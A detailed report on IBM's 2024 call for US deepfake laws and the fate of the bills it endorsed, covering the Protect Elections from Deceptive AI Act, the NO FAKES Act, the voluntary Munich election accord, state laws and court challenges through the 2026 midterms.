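# IBM's February 2024 call for US laws against deepfakes, and what became of the bills it backed

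## What IBM asked lawmakers to do in February 2024

In late February 2024 IBM published *Here's what policymakers can do about deepfakes, right now*, a short policy paper asking lawmakers, chiefly those in the US Congress, to pass laws against harmful deepfakes. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wrote it with Joshua New, a senior fellow at IBM Policy Lab, the company's in-house policy group. They defined deepfakes as realistic AI-generated audio, video or images that can recreate a person's likeness. They wanted legal protection for elections, for creators such as musicians and actors, and for people's privacy, and for each they named a US bill that IBM supported.

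IBM probably announced its position on Wednesday 28 February and posted its newsroom entry the next day. The entry, *Here's What Policymakers Can Do About Deepfakes, Right Now* (2024), is dated Thursday 29 February, but *IBM calls for stricter regulatory posture on deepfakes*, a report on the government-technology news site Nextgov, places the announcement on a Wednesday.

Montgomery and New insisted that the risks were not speculative, and they linked to news coverage of a recent case. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated phone calls that used an AI-made imitation of President Joe Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telephone and broadcasting regulator, soon confirmed that AI-generated voices in such robocalls were illegal. O'Brien and Swenson (2024) pointed out in the Associated Press article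 *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* that the ruling did not cover fake audio on social media or in campaign advertisements. Senator Mark Warner (2026), a Virginia Democrat, later wrote to technology companies that the robocall and other manipulation before the 2024 vote had largely failed to affect the elections, but that the tools had since grown far more capable.

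### The three requests

Montgomery and New wanted lawmakers to prohibit the distribution of "materially deceptive" election deepfakes, including those that mislead voters about where, when or how to vote and those that show a candidate in a scandal or making a controversial statement. They named the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bill from Democratic senators Amy Klobuchar and Chris Coons and Republican senators Josh Hawley and Susan Collins. IBM said it would curb the use of AI to depict federal candidates falsely in political advertisements intended to influence an election.

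That is narrower than the request. For example, a clip of a cloned election official giving the wrong polling date would deceive voters in the way Montgomery and New feared, but would not depict a candidate. They also suggested laws that would let candidates seek damages or force the removal of deceptive material in advertisements and fundraising, while preserving free speech.

To protect creators, Montgomery and New wanted to hold people accountable for producing unauthorized deepfakes of performances, and platforms accountable if they "knowingly disseminate" them. Some jurisdictions already forbid the commercial use of a person's likeness without permission, but Montgomery and New objected that these laws are inconsistent and that few expressly cover digital replicas (realistic computer-generated copies of a voice or appearance) or the use of a likeness after death. They therefore backed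 the NO FAKES Act, which would federally protect people whose voice or likeness someone else generates without consent.

To protect privacy, Montgomery and New asked for strong criminal and civil liability for people who distribute, or threaten to distribute, intimate material without consent, whether or not it was made with AI. They wanted the harshest penalties when the victim is a minor. They backed the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, a bill from Representative Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat. It would let victims sue for damages, and IBM saw it as a federal baseline beneath uneven state laws on "revenge porn". According to Nextgov, IBM had not publicly endorsed the bill before.

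IBM would put liability mainly on the people who make or spread a harmful fake. It names platforms as possible defendants only in its request about creators, and only if they know what they are spreading. It does not name the companies that build general-purpose AI models as defendants.

Montgomery and New also pointed to two European Union laws that IBM supported. The Digital Services Act gives large internet platforms duties over the content they carry, and the European Commission had recently proposed further steps platforms could take to reduce risks to elections. The AI Act includes transparency rules meant to make clear when content is not authentic.

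### Where the bills stood, and how a bill becomes law

IBM endorsed NO FAKES before it was introduced in Congress. Coons, Klobuchar and two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Thom Tillis, had released a discussion draft on 12 October 2023 (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Tillis announce draft of bill*, 2023). Legislators circulate such drafts for comment before they commit to a text. The senators introduced the bill in the summer of 2024, and the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn listed IBM among the bill's endorsers. The other two bills were already before Congress when IBM published its paper.

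A US bill begins in either the House of Representatives or the Senate and normally goes first to a committee. The committee can hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send the bill to the full chamber, known as the floor, which most bills never reach. In the Senate, opponents can usually hold up a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. The Senate can also pass a bill without a recorded vote by unanimous consent, but any one senator can block this by objecting. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president to sign or veto.

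Each Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not become law by the end of it lapse. Their sponsors have to reintroduce them in the next Congress and start over, whatever progress the bills had made. The Congress that IBM was addressing ended on 3 January 2025, so its members had about ten months left to pass the bills.

### The Munich accord

Less than two weeks before it called for legislation, IBM joined a voluntary pledge called the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, or Munich accord. Twenty companies announced the accord on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference. The announcement, AI Elections Accord's *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), lists IBM alongside AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, platforms such as Meta, TikTok and X, and several security firms.

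The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines deceptive election content in two parts. The first is convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively fake or alter how candidates, election officials and other key figures look, sound or act. The second is AI-generated material that gives voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote. The definition is broader than the candidate-centred bill that IBM endorsed.

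The companies promised eight steps through 2024:

- develop technology, such as watermarks or signed metadata, to help establish where content came from
- assess their AI models for the risk of deceptive election content
- seek to detect such content on their platforms
- seek to "appropriately address" what they find
- share good practice and explore ways to share tools across the industry
- tell the public how they handle such content
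- consult civil society groups and academics
- support public education

Most of this wording gives companies wide discretion. A company can keep a promise to "seek to" detect something without detecting much, and the commitments applied only where relevant to each company's services (Munich Security Conference, 2024). O'Brien and Swenson reported that the signatories were not committing to ban or remove deepfakes. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told the reporters that each company had its own content policies and that the accord was not an attempt to impose a "straitjacket".

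Critics called the accord vague and unenforceable. *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024), a commentary from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, accepted these criticisms but argued that they were beside the point, because nobody had a complete solution to impose and even a perfect one would have come too late for that year's elections.

A year later the accord's results were hard to judge. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, reviewed them in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It found that the accord, which by then had 27 signatories, neither required reporting nor provided for independent audits, so the institute's researchers had to rely on the companies' own accounts. IBM had answered a letter from Warner in 2024 but had not sent a progress update for the accord's website or replied to the institute's questions. Based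 only on IBM's reply to Warner, the Brennan Center (2025) judged that the company had met two of the eight commitments, partly met four, and failed to show progress on the other two, which were assessing its models for election risks and dealing with deceptive content.

IBM may have missed some marks more because of its line of business than for lack of effort. The accord excluded AI models intended mainly for business customers, which are much of what IBM sells. The Brennan Center marked some commitments "not applicable" for companies such as the chip designer Arm, but graded IBM on all eight.

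Montgomery and New wrote that the moment required "both technical and legal solutions". They did not explain why at length, but much of the reasoning is in the Munich text. Its signatories conceded that no combination of watermarks, metadata and detection tools could fully remove the risk, and that protecting elections would require government leadership. A watermark helps only if the toolmaker adds it and someone later checks for it. Someone intent on deception could also choose a tool whose maker had not signed the pledge, such as the popular image generator Midjourney.

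Victims also can't sue anyone under a voluntary accord. In August 2024, Senator Mark Warner's office published the signatories' letters in *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024), and Warner complained that few signatories offered clear ways to report impersonation and get a remedy. A law can punish the person responsible for a fake, but enforcing it still requires technical help to establish that the clip is fake and where it came from.

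### Precision regulation

IBM calls its general approach precision regulation, which means regulating harmful uses of a technology rather than the technology itself. Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, the co-directors of IBM Policy Lab, applied the idea to AI in a January 2020 paper, which IBM (2023) reissued. They wanted a company's obligations to depend on how risky an application is and on the company's role in it, so a firm supplying tools might have different duties from one operating a finished system. High-risk uses would require detailed, auditable risk assessments, while a cursory check would be enough for some low-risk uses.

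Montgomery (2023) used the example of a wrench to explain this reasoning to a US Senate committee. A worker can use a wrench to assemble a desk or build an airplane, but the rules for desks and airplanes are not based on the wrench. Applied to deepfakes, this means punishing a person who circulates a fake of a candidate to sway voters, but not regulating the general-purpose software used to make it.

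Chris Padilla, IBM's vice president for government and regulatory affairs, summarized IBM's position for reporters at the press briefing on the deepfake paper as "regulate risk, promote open source and have accountability." Open-source AI developers, including IBM, publish their models for others to use and modify. A law that made developers responsible for everything others did with those models would make publishing them much riskier. Padilla also called existing copyright law "pretty good" at protecting creators, with certain gaps to fill, which helps explain why IBM wanted a few targeted bills rather than a general AI law to protect them.

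When IBM launched its proposals in 2020, Fortune (2020) described the goal as rules stricter than industry might write on its own but less strict than governments might impose.

### How IBM repeated the call

Padilla soon took a harder line on platforms than the paper had. In Seoul on 20 March 2024, he told reporters that both the people who post deepfakes and the platforms that are slow to take them down should face legal liability, according to Daum's *Big Tech should be legally liable for deepfakes, IBM VP says*. In February, IBM had referred to platforms that knowingly spread unauthorized copies of performances. A penalty for slow removal would be more demanding, since platforms would have to take deepfakes down quickly to avoid it.

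Montgomery returned to all three themes in April, urging swift rules to protect elections, creators and the public in an interview with Albarazi (2024), *IBM Privacy Head Says AI Needs Transparency To Be Trusted*. A week later, on 24 April, she focused on elections in *IBM's AI Ethics Governance Approach to Deepfakes*, written for the software industry group BSA. She called on governments everywhere to ban deceptive election deepfakes before voters went to the polls, and again asked Congress to pass the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act.

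IBM also continued to back NO FAKES, and the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn still listed it as an endorser in June 2026 in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*. Stephen Braim, an IBM government-affairs executive for the Asia-Pacific region, supported regulation ahead of the 2025 Philippine elections in an interview with Martinez, in *Deepfake can cause problems in the 2025 PH elections*. Braim was not discussing the American elections bill, and it is unclear whether IBM has publicly renewed its call for that bill since April 2024.

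### What the rules would cost IBM

IBM sells mainly to businesses and runs no large social platform, so the burden of the rules it recommended would fairly clearly fall on others, though it is an inference that IBM recommended them for that reason. The paper proposes liability for people who make or spread fakes and for platforms that carry them. Padilla acknowledged the conflict in Seoul, saying "The platforms don't like that position" because they do not want to face lawsuits over slow removals.

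There was a precedent in 2019, when IBM supported limits on Section 230, the US law that shields internet companies from most liability for what their users post (Nix 2019, *IBM Joins Call to Trim Liability Shield for Google, Facebook*). A commentary that year on the news site Zawya noted that IBM was not really in the business of user-generated content. Daphne Keller, a Stanford law lecturer and former Google lawyer, said in Stanford CIS's *IBM, Marriott and Mickey Mouse Take On Tech's Favorite Law* that some companies attacking Section 230 wanted to constrain technology firms they competed with. She was talking about companies in general, and neither her remark nor the Zawya commentary was about deepfakes.

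IBM gave other reasons. In 2019 it argued that courts had protected companies that knowingly hosted illegal content, and that Section 230, written to help the early internet grow, had not kept up with the internet's power. It proposed to keep the law's protection for companies that take "reasonable care" to curb unlawful uses of their services. The Zawya commentary added a defensive reason, that an outright change to Section 230 might affect businesses well beyond the online platforms. On deepfakes, Montgomery and New cited the harm to voters, performers and victims of sexual abuse. Braim gave a more commercial reason, that misuse undermines public trust in a useful technology.

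IBM has also supported rules that would bind its own business. Its precision-regulation paper proposed risk assessments, disclosure and bias testing for firms that provide AI systems, as IBM does. IBM also backed the EU's AI Act, which regulates high-risk systems in fields such as education and law enforcement. Its deepfake proposals placed far fewer demands on its own business.

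## A ban on deceptive AI media about candidates

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would make it illegal to knowingly distribute certain AI-made fakes to influence a federal election or raise money. Klobuchar, Hawley, Coons, Collins and Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced it in the Senate in September 2023 as S. 2770. A committee approved it, but the full Senate never voted on it. Klobuchar reintroduced it in March 2025 as S. 1213.

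### What the bill would prohibit

The ban would apply to any "person, political committee, or other entity", so it would reach a private individual as well as a campaign. The only people it sets out to protect are candidates for federal office, meaning the presidency, the Senate or the House. To be deceptive under the bill, an image, recording or video must be a product of AI, appear authentic, and have at least one of two effects on a reasonable person who has considered its quality and where it appeared:

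- The person would have a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" of someone's appearance, speech or conduct than the unaltered original would give. This fits doctored recordings.
- The person would believe that it accurately shows someone's appearance, speech or conduct when it does not. This also fits recordings that have no original.

The bill bans "materially deceptive" media but defines only "deceptive" media, so courts would have to work out what "materially" adds.

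Distributors would break the law only if they acted "knowingly", but the bill does not specify whether they must know that the clip is fake. A court would probably require that knowledge, which would protect people who share a convincing fake in good faith. The bill requires that distributors intend to influence an election or solicit funds, as campaigns do with nearly everything they put out, but not that they intend to deceive.

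IBM's Montgomery and New asked for a ban on distribution, but then wrote that the bill would curtail the use of AI "to generate" deceptive content in political advertisements. Montgomery (2024) repeated this description in April. The wording probably came from the sponsors, since a press release from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Klobuchar, Coons, Collins Introduce Bipartisan Legislation* (2023), describes the bill in almost the same terms. But the bill does not prohibit generating content. Someone could legally make a fake of a candidate without distributing it, and the company that supplied the software would not be liable just for supplying it. This fits IBM's policy of regulating harmful uses better than IBM's description does. The bill also covers more than advertisements, which became one of the main objections to it.

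The bill has three exceptions. Broadcasters and streaming services could show a fake in genuine news coverage if they clearly acknowledged doubts about its authenticity. Newspapers, magazines and news websites could publish one if they clearly stated that it did not accurately represent the candidate. Satire and parody would be exempt even without a label, though the bill defines neither.

A candidate who appears in a fake, or is the subject of one, could ask a court to stop its distribution, and the court would have to give the case priority. The candidate could also sue for damages, but the bill sets no minimum award. The candidate would have to prove the violation by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases, and the court could order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees. Deceived voters could not sue. The ban would become part of the Federal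 Election Campaign Act, the main US campaign finance law. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces that law, so it could presumably pursue violations too.

Klobuchar told the Senate that technology companies wanted to be able to point to "a law that says we have to take it down", according to the Congressional Record (2024). The bill would not quite give them such a law, because it has no notice-and-takedown procedure requiring platforms to remove material after a valid complaint, and it does not change Section 230. A platform might have no clear duty to act until a court ordered it to.

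The committee replaced the 2023 text in May 2024, mostly with small changes. It lengthened the definition of AI and changed "with the intent to" influence an election to "for the purpose of" influencing one. It also dropped a clause that would have made every violation defamation per se, for which the law generally presumes harm to the victim. The 2025 bill has the same operative text as the committee's version.

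### Three test cases

The New Hampshire robocall matches the federal bill's terms fairly well, because the consultant behind it knowingly distributed a fake of Biden to influence a primary. A jury nonetheless acquitted the consultant of all state charges in June 2025, as Gardner and Cleland (2026) recount in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*. The defense had argued that the national party had not sanctioned the primary and that Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot. The second argument would be weaker under the federal bill, because federal campaign law defines a candidate mainly by money raised or spent, not by ballot listing.

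Even so, the bill might not have helped Biden much. An injunction would have come too late to stop the calls, and Biden won the primary through write-in votes, so he would have struggled to prove much harm. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million under existing rules against disguising a caller's number.

The ban would probably not cover an AI clone of an election official giving the wrong polling date. The bill does also cover deceptive media that someone distributes while carrying out a "Federal election activity", even if the media does not show a candidate. But the part of campaign law that it cites for this term covers only public communications that refer to a federal candidate and promote or attack one. A message that only gave a false date would do neither. If the message also attacked a candidate, that candidate might be able to sue, but the official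 could not.

This gap may matter more now than it did in 2023. Gardner and Cleland report that election officials worry less about fake candidate advertisements than about fake evidence of fraud. Los Angeles County's registrar said people had used AI to manipulate public footage of ballot counting during California's June 2026 primary. The bill would not normally cover such footage either.

The clearest match is a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate in the 2026 midterms, which Fortune described in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026). It showed a federal candidate giving a speech that never took place, in material meant to influence an election. The people responsible could still argue that it was satire, or point to a label if they had used one. The bill does not exempt labelled fakes, but a reasonable viewer who noticed a prominent label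 would be less likely to believe the video. A few seconds of small print would be a much weaker defense.

### Who supported it

Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, joined the five senators who introduced the bill as a cosponsor, according to Sen. Amy Klobuchar's office. Representatives Derek Kilmer, a Washington Democrat, and Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, led a companion bill in the House. Microsoft endorsed the Senate bill soon after its introduction, according to the *Protect Elections From Deceptive AI Act* page in Tech Policy Press' legislation tracker. By July 2024, Klobuchar was also naming OpenAI, IBM and Salesforce as supporters. Trevor Potter, a former Republican chairman of the FEC, backed the bill too, as did more than 40 national security experts and current or former officials, including the former defense secretaries Chuck Hagel and Leon Panetta.

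The sponsors' best argument was about timing. In *AI Deepfakes*, an essay for the Aspen Institute, Coons described a fake recording from Slovakia's 2023 election in which a party leader seemed to discuss buying votes. It appeared during the 48-hour quiet period before the vote, when neither the leader nor the media could publicly refute it. The leader's party came second after polls had shown a much closer race. Coons conceded that it was unclear whether a deepfake had yet swung an election.

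Coons also assured readers that only people who use AI "to maliciously influence an election" risked a lawsuit. But the bill does not require malice, and it covers people who knowingly distribute a fake that someone else made.

### The objections

Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the senior Republican on the Senate Rules Committee, led the opposition with Mitch McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader. They had three main objections.

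Fischer and McConnell noted that federal campaign finance law had regulated political money, including paid advertising, for 50 years. The bill would restrict what people distribute whether or not anyone pays for it. Fischer concluded that there was "no precedent for this restriction", Feiner reported in The Verge. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, made the same complaint in its *Testimony*.

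They were right that the ban covers unpaid posts, since nothing in it depends on payment. Klobuchar replied that Democratic and Republican lawyers had drafted the bill narrowly, with exceptions for satire and news, and that it was for "the worst of the worst". She added that Hawley would never support anything too broad. None of this explains why the bill should cover unpaid posts. A better reply would be that a free post can deceive as many voters as a paid advertisement, but the sponsors would then have to defend an expansion of campaign law.

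McConnell (2024), in *McConnell Opening Remarks At Rules Committee Markup On A.I. In Political Speech*, argued that the ban was vague because Congress had not settled on a definition of AI, let alone of "deepfake", and the "reasonable person" test was ill-defined. He said senators shown a dozen political advertisements would disagree about which were intentionally misleading, and he feared that politicians would therefore gain a new tool to take down speech they disliked. Fischer thought the ban could cover advertisements made with ordinary editing software, and that uncertainty would discourage lawful speech.

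McConnell's comparison is partly wrong, because the bill would have a court decide whether an advertisement's depiction was misleading, not whether its argument was. A distorted attack on someone's voting record, read by a narrator over real footage, would remain legal. But Fischer had a point about editing software. Klobuchar's companion bill, the AI Transparency in Elections Act, would require disclaimers on political advertisements substantially generated by AI, and it expressly excludes minor changes such as cropping and color editing. The deepfake bill has no such exclusion, leaving only the words "fundamentally different" and Klobuchar's assurance that the drafting was narrow to protect harmless edits.

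Fischer argued that states should regulate their own elections, that many had already acted, and that the bills would "federalize" the issue (Roll Call, 2024). Fischer said state laws already let campaigns seek the removal of fraudulent or defamatory advertisements, perhaps faster than a federal process would. According to MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, Fischer also said the bills sought to preempt (override) state law.

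Klobuchar answered that the bill covered only federal candidates and left state rules alone, and that the country could not rely on a "patchwork" of state laws and voluntary commitments. The bill has no preemption clause, but it would add the ban to the Federal Election Campaign Act, whose preemption clause overrides state law on elections to federal office. The ban could therefore displace state deepfake laws where they protect candidates for Congress or the presidency. Fischer was probably right about that, though races for governor or mayor would be unaffected.

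Civil liberties groups went further and called the bill unconstitutional. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and four other organizations signed TechFreedom's letter to the committee, *S. 2770, The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2024). They pointed out that the First Amendment generally protects even false speech, and that courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict political speech based on its content. Under that standard, the government must show that a law addresses a real problem and restricts no more speech than necessary. The signatories thought the bill met neither requirement. They cited studies in which deepfakes were not significantly more persuasive than other deceptive media, and objected that the ban would apply to a message between friends a year before an election.

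The signatories' best example was an advertisement from a 2022 congressional primary in North Carolina. In it, a deepfake of the candidate Bo Hines spoke a real quote from a 2017 article, "I'm a lot more liberal on certain social issues". The signatories argued that the bill would ban this ad. But a 2020 Biden campaign video that cut more than a dozen sentences from a Donald Trump speech, so that Trump seemed to call COVID-19 a hoax, would stay legal because it was made without AI.

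IBM wants to regulate harmful uses rather than technologies, yet it endorsed a ban that depends on which technology someone used. A hired impressionist could have recorded the Biden robocall without violating the ban.

The signatories' preferred remedy was counterspeech, which means exposing a lie by answering it. They wrote that this was already working because journalists and campaigns were quickly debunking nearly all notable political deepfakes. That is a good argument against a year-round ban, but it is much less convincing for cases like the Slovak recording, which left almost no time for an answer.

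### How the bill stalled

The Rules Committee approved the bill by 9 votes to 2 on 15 May 2024, but the margin overstated its support. MeriTalk reported that six Republicans were absent. According to Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security*, the count left out senators who voted by proxy, including McConnell and Ted Cruz, who both opposed the bill. Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* described the vote as party-line. Klobuchar said the bill's Republican support was outside the committee.

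The next month, advocacy groups asked the Senate's leaders for a quick floor vote, in a letter that Verified Voting (2024) published. On 31 July, less than 100 days before the election, Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Fischer blocked the request, calling the bill overly broad and saying that it recycled parts of the For the People Act, a large Democratic elections bill that had failed. Klobuchar then made the same request for the disclaimer bill, and Fischer blocked that too, according to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024). Klobuchar hoped to reach a deal on disclaimers in the fall, but both bills lapsed in January 2025.

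The same five senators introduced the new bill on 31 March 2025. It went back to the Rules Committee, which McConnell now chaired. *Bill Texts* (2025), from the legislation-tracking service LegiScan, lists no amendments and no action after that referral.

The bill will lapse again when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its main sponsor, Klobuchar, won the election for governor of Minnesota in November 2026 and takes office on 4 January, according to MPR News' *Amy Klobuchar is Minnesota's next governor. What happens to her Senate seat?* (2026). Another senator would have to reintroduce the bill.

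### State laws and the courts

States have moved much faster. In May 2024, Klobuchar counted at least 14 states with laws on AI in elections, and by the end of July she counted 18. Gardner and Cleland put the number with election deepfake laws at 31 in 2026. Some of these laws ban certain deepfakes, often only in the weeks before a vote, while others require a disclaimer. Gardner and Cleland write that courts have generally been more receptive to disclosure rules than to bans.

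California's ban, AB 2839, is the main example for Congress of how such a ban can fail in court. It covered "materially deceptive" digital content from 120 days before an election to 60 days after, whether or not anyone had used AI, and almost anyone who received the content could sue. Christopher Kohls, who made a parody video with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged it. A federal court blocked the law in 2024 and struck it down in 2025, finding that it covered parody and satire and that counterspeech was a less restrictive remedy. The same judge struck down a companion law requiring large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230. A court struck down Hawaii's ban in January 2026.

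Minnesota bans deepfakes of candidates in the 90 days before an election. Kohls and a Republican state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged that law too, but in January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend it. The judge found that Kohls's labelled parodies fell outside the law and that Franson had waited too long to sue. The judge did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment, and the social media company X filed its own challenge in April 2025.

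Texas still has its 2019 ban. It applies only to fabricated videos within 30 days of an election, and only if someone intends both to deceive and to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Gardner and Cleland think the ban is more likely to survive because it is so narrow, though they acknowledge that it has not faced a challenge like California's.

The federal bill falls between the California and Texas laws. Unlike California's law, it exempts satire outright and lets only candidates sue. But it has no time limit and doesn't require intent to deceive, so it would restrict some speech that the Texas law allows. Its sponsors could improve its chances in court by adding a time limit and an intent requirement.

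### Federal rules and the 2026 midterms

The FEC declined in September 2024 to write new rules on AI in campaign advertising. Instead, it issued an interpretation that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies regardless of the technology used. That ban mainly stops candidates and their agents from falsely claiming to speak for an opponent on a matter that damages the opponent, and stops anyone from fraudulently raising money in a candidate's name. It does not clearly cover an independent group that attributes invented statements to a candidate.

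In July 2026, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, proposed extending an existing fraud rule through the AI Ads Act. The bill would prohibit using content made wholly or partly with AI to fraudulently misrepresent candidates or political committees, and the misrepresentation would no longer have to be damaging, according to *Bill Targets Fraudulent AI Political Ads* (IANS, 2026). It would also write bipartisan FEC recommendations into law. Schiff had first introduced the bill in the House during the 2023–2025 Congress, and its supporters include the watchdog group Common Cause. Extending an existing rule may be easier to defend in court than creating a new category of banned media. Congress did not pass the bill before the midterms.

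Campaigns therefore went into the November 2026 elections without federal rules written for AI, as the lawyer Matthew Shapanka noted in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, November 2026) reported that spending on these ads was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and that Republican-affiliated groups ran about 90% of them. By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. Fortune reported that more than 70% of them did not disclose its use.

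Most of that $187 million probably did not pay for anything the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, which Klobuchar's disclaimer bill would be more likely to cover. Others used it to create fantasy scenes. The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) described a July advertisement in which Governor Gavin Newsom operates a robotic Democratic Party machine that picks Xavier Becerra as California's next governor. The Act would not ban this advertisement, because the race was for state office and no reasonable viewer would think the machine was real.

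## A federal right over one's voice and likeness

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone, not only candidates for federal office, a federal property right to decide who may use a digital replica of their voice or appearance. It would also let them sue anyone who publishes one without permission. Senators Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar and Tillis introduced the latest version, S. 4591, on 20 May 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in June, but Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has twice blocked it on the Senate floor.

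### The gap in existing law

The sponsors' usual example is "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song that used AI copies of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. It drew hundreds of thousands of listeners before streaming services removed it, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Copyright protects a particular song or recording but not the sound of a singer's voice, so a new song in an imitated voice may not copy anything protected.

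Defamation law would not help much either, because it covers false statements that damage someone's reputation, and a catchy song might do no damage. Defamation law better fits another of the sponsors' examples, in which a Maryland school athletic director was charged over a fake recording of the principal making racist comments.

State likeness laws, often called rights of publicity, come closest to what the sponsors want. But IBM complained that they are inconsistent and that few expressly cover digital replicas or use after a person's death. *No Fakes Act*, an online copy of the Wikipedia article on the bill, describes the same gap and notes that there is no federal right of publicity. The US Copyright Office reached a similar conclusion in July 2024 and recommended a federal law. By then, Tennessee had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects everyone's voice and likeness and lets record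 labels enforce the rights of artists under contract. A singer's protection therefore depends heavily on which state's law applies.

### What the right would cover

The committee's version, printed in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as a person's voice or visual likeness. It must show a performance or appearance that never happened, or materially alter the fundamental character of one that did. Neither a crude cartoon nor a recording by a human impressionist would qualify.

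People could license the right but not sell it while alive, and creditors could not seize it in a bankruptcy. A license could last at most 10 years and would need a signed, reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A child's license could last at most five years, would need a court's approval, and would end when the child turned 18. These rules would stop a young performer from signing away their voice for life. They would not apply where a union contract already covers digital replicas.

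After a person's death, the right would pass to their heirs for 10 years. The heirs could then renew it for five years at a time if they had made active, authorized public use of the voice or likeness in the previous two years. It would end no later than 70 years after the death. The committee made renewal much easier for performers' estates by counting the commercial availability of an old recording or film as active use. The heirs of someone who never performed would probably lose the right after 10 years.

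The bill would also cover people who are already dead. Elvis Presley's estate, for example, could register the right soon after the law took effect if it showed recent authorized use. Presley died in August 1977, so the estate could keep renewing the right until August 2047.

### Who could be sued

The bill creates liability for making an unauthorized replica available to the public. It also creates liability for distributing a product or service that is primarily designed to make unauthorized replicas of specific people, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose.

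An app sold as a Drake voice generator could therefore be illegal, but a general-purpose voice or image generator would not be illegal just because a customer used it to imitate Drake. A separate provision protects the makers of such tools from liability for replicas their customers publish. This approach matches IBM's policy of regulating harmful uses, and it protects companies that publish AI models, including IBM.

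IBM had asked Congress to hold people accountable for producing unauthorized deepfakes of performers. The 2026 bill does not go that far, because someone who made a replica and kept it private would not violate it. A person who published one would be liable only if they knew it was an unauthorized replica or deliberately avoided finding out.

NO FAKES would also fill part of a gap in the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. If someone cloned an election official's voice to give out the wrong polling date, the official could sue under the bill, since the right belongs to everyone, but the misled voters still could not.

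### Notice, takedown and counter-notice

A platform would normally become liable for a user's post only after it received a valid notice or a court order. The notice would have to identify the person and the material, and state a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorized and not covered by the exceptions for news, satire and similar uses. To keep its safe harbor, the platform would have to remove the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". It would have no fixed deadline, whereas the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law on intimate images, gives platforms 48 hours.

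Sites that mainly host users' uploads, such as YouTube, would also have to remove later uploads that match the reported file's "digital fingerprint", a code computed from a file so that software can recognize copies of it. Platforms would have no other duty to search for replicas. Search engines, app stores and cloud storage companies could opt into the system by registering a contact with the Copyright Office.

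Section 230 would not protect a platform that ignored a notice. It has an exception for intellectual property laws, and under its own terms, the bill counts as one for this purpose.

A user who thinks a removal was mistaken could send a counter-notice explaining, under penalty of perjury, why the post was lawful. The user would have to accept the jurisdiction of a federal court and sign the counter-notice by hand in front of a notary, although the person who complained could sign electronically. The platform could then restore the post after at least 14 days, unless the complainant sued. It would not be required to, because the bill only sets out what a platform must do if it "opts to replace" the material.

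### What a violation would cost

A successful plaintiff would receive either actual damages plus the violator's profits, or a fixed sum if that is higher. For one fake song, the fixed sums are:

| Who is liable | Fixed damages for one song |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 |
| A platform that made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 |
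| A platform that made no such effort | $5,000 per copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 |

A platform in the last row would owe $50,000 for 10 copies and reach the $750,000 cap at 150. Without the cap, 1,000 copies would come to $5 million. Each transmission counts, so a court might find that 150 plays of a single upload were enough to reach the cap.

That is 30 times the $25,000 a platform would owe if it had tried to comply but wrongly left the song up. A platform that met all the safe harbor's conditions would owe nothing. The larger penalty therefore mainly gives platforms a reason to set up a takedown system, while the smaller one gives them a reason to remove a post when in doubt.

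### How the bill changed

The 2023 discussion draft that IBM endorsed would have protected a likeness for a fixed 70 years after death, and it had no notice-and-takedown system. The 2024 bill introduced that system and the shorter, renewable term. The 2025 bill, S. 1367, added the fingerprint rule and a way to identify anonymous users by subpoena.

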